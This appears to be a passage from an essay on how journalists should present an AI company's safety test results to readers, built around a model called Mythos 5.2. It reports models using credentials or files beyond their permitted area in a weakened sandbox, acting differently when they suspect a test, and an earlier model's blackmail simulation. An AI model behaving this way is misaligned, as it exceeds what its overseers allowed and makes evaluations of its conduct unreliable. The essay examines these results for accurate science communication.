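> In a test by Anthropic, its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its permitted area in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for an older model, Mythos 5, and 3.3 percent for a recent one, Opus 5.5. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the barriers, so the rate in ordinary use could be very different. In separate tests, Mythos 5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test and letting this affect its behavior in 43 percent of cases, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic says this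 makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict. Anthropic produced these figures itself. METR, an outside organization, evaluated the model's ability to do AI research, not these behaviors.

The LessWrong user cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the figures on suspicion come from an automated review of transcripts, in which an AI judge scores how far signs of suspicion inside the model connect to something it did. If a writer puts the 43 percent next to the 3.1 percent without saying that they come from different tests, readers could think the model suspected a trap in 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios.

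cheema also complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how suspicion changes the model's behavior, even of whether it makes the model behave better or worse. Readers will probably assume that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, as Claude Opus 4 did in the blackmail simulation. For Mythos 5.2, that is only a guess.

The sentence about outside checking is also easy to get wrong. Writing that METR evaluated the model before its release would be accurate, but readers would assume METR had confirmed the sandbox result. METR (2026) was assessing whether the model could speed up AI research. It worked without payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

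A writer could also quote an independent reader of Anthropic's results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low, but objected to Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached one of the company's autonomy thresholds. That objection makes his agreement more credible. However, he relied on the company's published account of its tests and did not repeat them.

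Anthropic limits who can use Mythos, which some readers may find reassuring. But according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the same underlying model is available to everyone as Fable, with added safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing the model, so readers can't assume they would also stop it from breaking rules on its own.

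### What supports the fuller version

Each detail in the fuller version makes it more accurate, but there is much less evidence on how these details affect readers.

| Feature | Why accuracy requires it | Evidence of its effect on readers |
|---|---|---|
| An actual event rather than a prediction | A prediction may never come true | Weak evidence about AI, from Engagious |
| The rate | Without it, readers can't tell rare behavior from common behavior | Inference from other subjects |
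| More than one comparison | The improvement is 92 percent or 6 percent, depending on the earlier model | Inference from other subjects |
| The setting | A weakened sandbox is unlike ordinary use | Informal evidence from the July argument about Hugging Face |
| The model's suspicion of a test | It may behave differently when it suspects one | None |
| Who checked | A company chooses what to publish about itself | Mostly inference from research on trusted sources |

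One reason to give rates comes from the skin cream puzzle, in which many people went by the largest number instead of comparing proportions. Percentages should prevent some of these mistakes because readers don't have to do the division themselves. But a reader who gets the arithmetic right may still find 3.1 percent terrifying or trivial.

The July argument about the Hugging Face attack is the best reason to describe the setting. OpenAI had left out the instructions, so people guessed at them, and several guessed wrong. The argument was not an experiment, though, and some of those people might have kept their opinions even if they had known the instructions from the start.

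The sentences about who checked the result rest on research showing that people give more weight to sources they trust. The reaction of the conservatives in the Engagious groups who were unmoved by AI executives fits that research, but no experiment has yet shown that an outside check makes skeptical readers take an AI company's result more seriously. Disclosing that Anthropic produced these figures itself could make some readers more skeptical.

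The fuller version may not narrow the gap, but both sides would at least be arguing about the same facts. In Plous's research, supporters and opponents of a technology each found something in the same description to confirm their view. Similarly, an alarmed reader of the fuller version can point to the 43 percent, and someone inclined to dismiss the report can point to the fall from 39.

Many people will see only the headline, so it has to include the most important details. "Anthropic Says New AI Broke Test Limits in 3% of Scenarios, Down From 39% for Older Model" gives the source, the setting, the rate and one comparison. It leaves out Opus 5.5 and the model's suspicion that it was being tested, and both omissions make the news look better than it is.

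Researchers could test these versions by randomly assigning liberals and conservatives to read them and measuring concern before and after. If they compared two versions and asked only afterward whether people were concerned, they would need about 12,500 people to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the effects on liberals and conservatives. That is only slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited, and also measuring concern beforehand would reduce the number.
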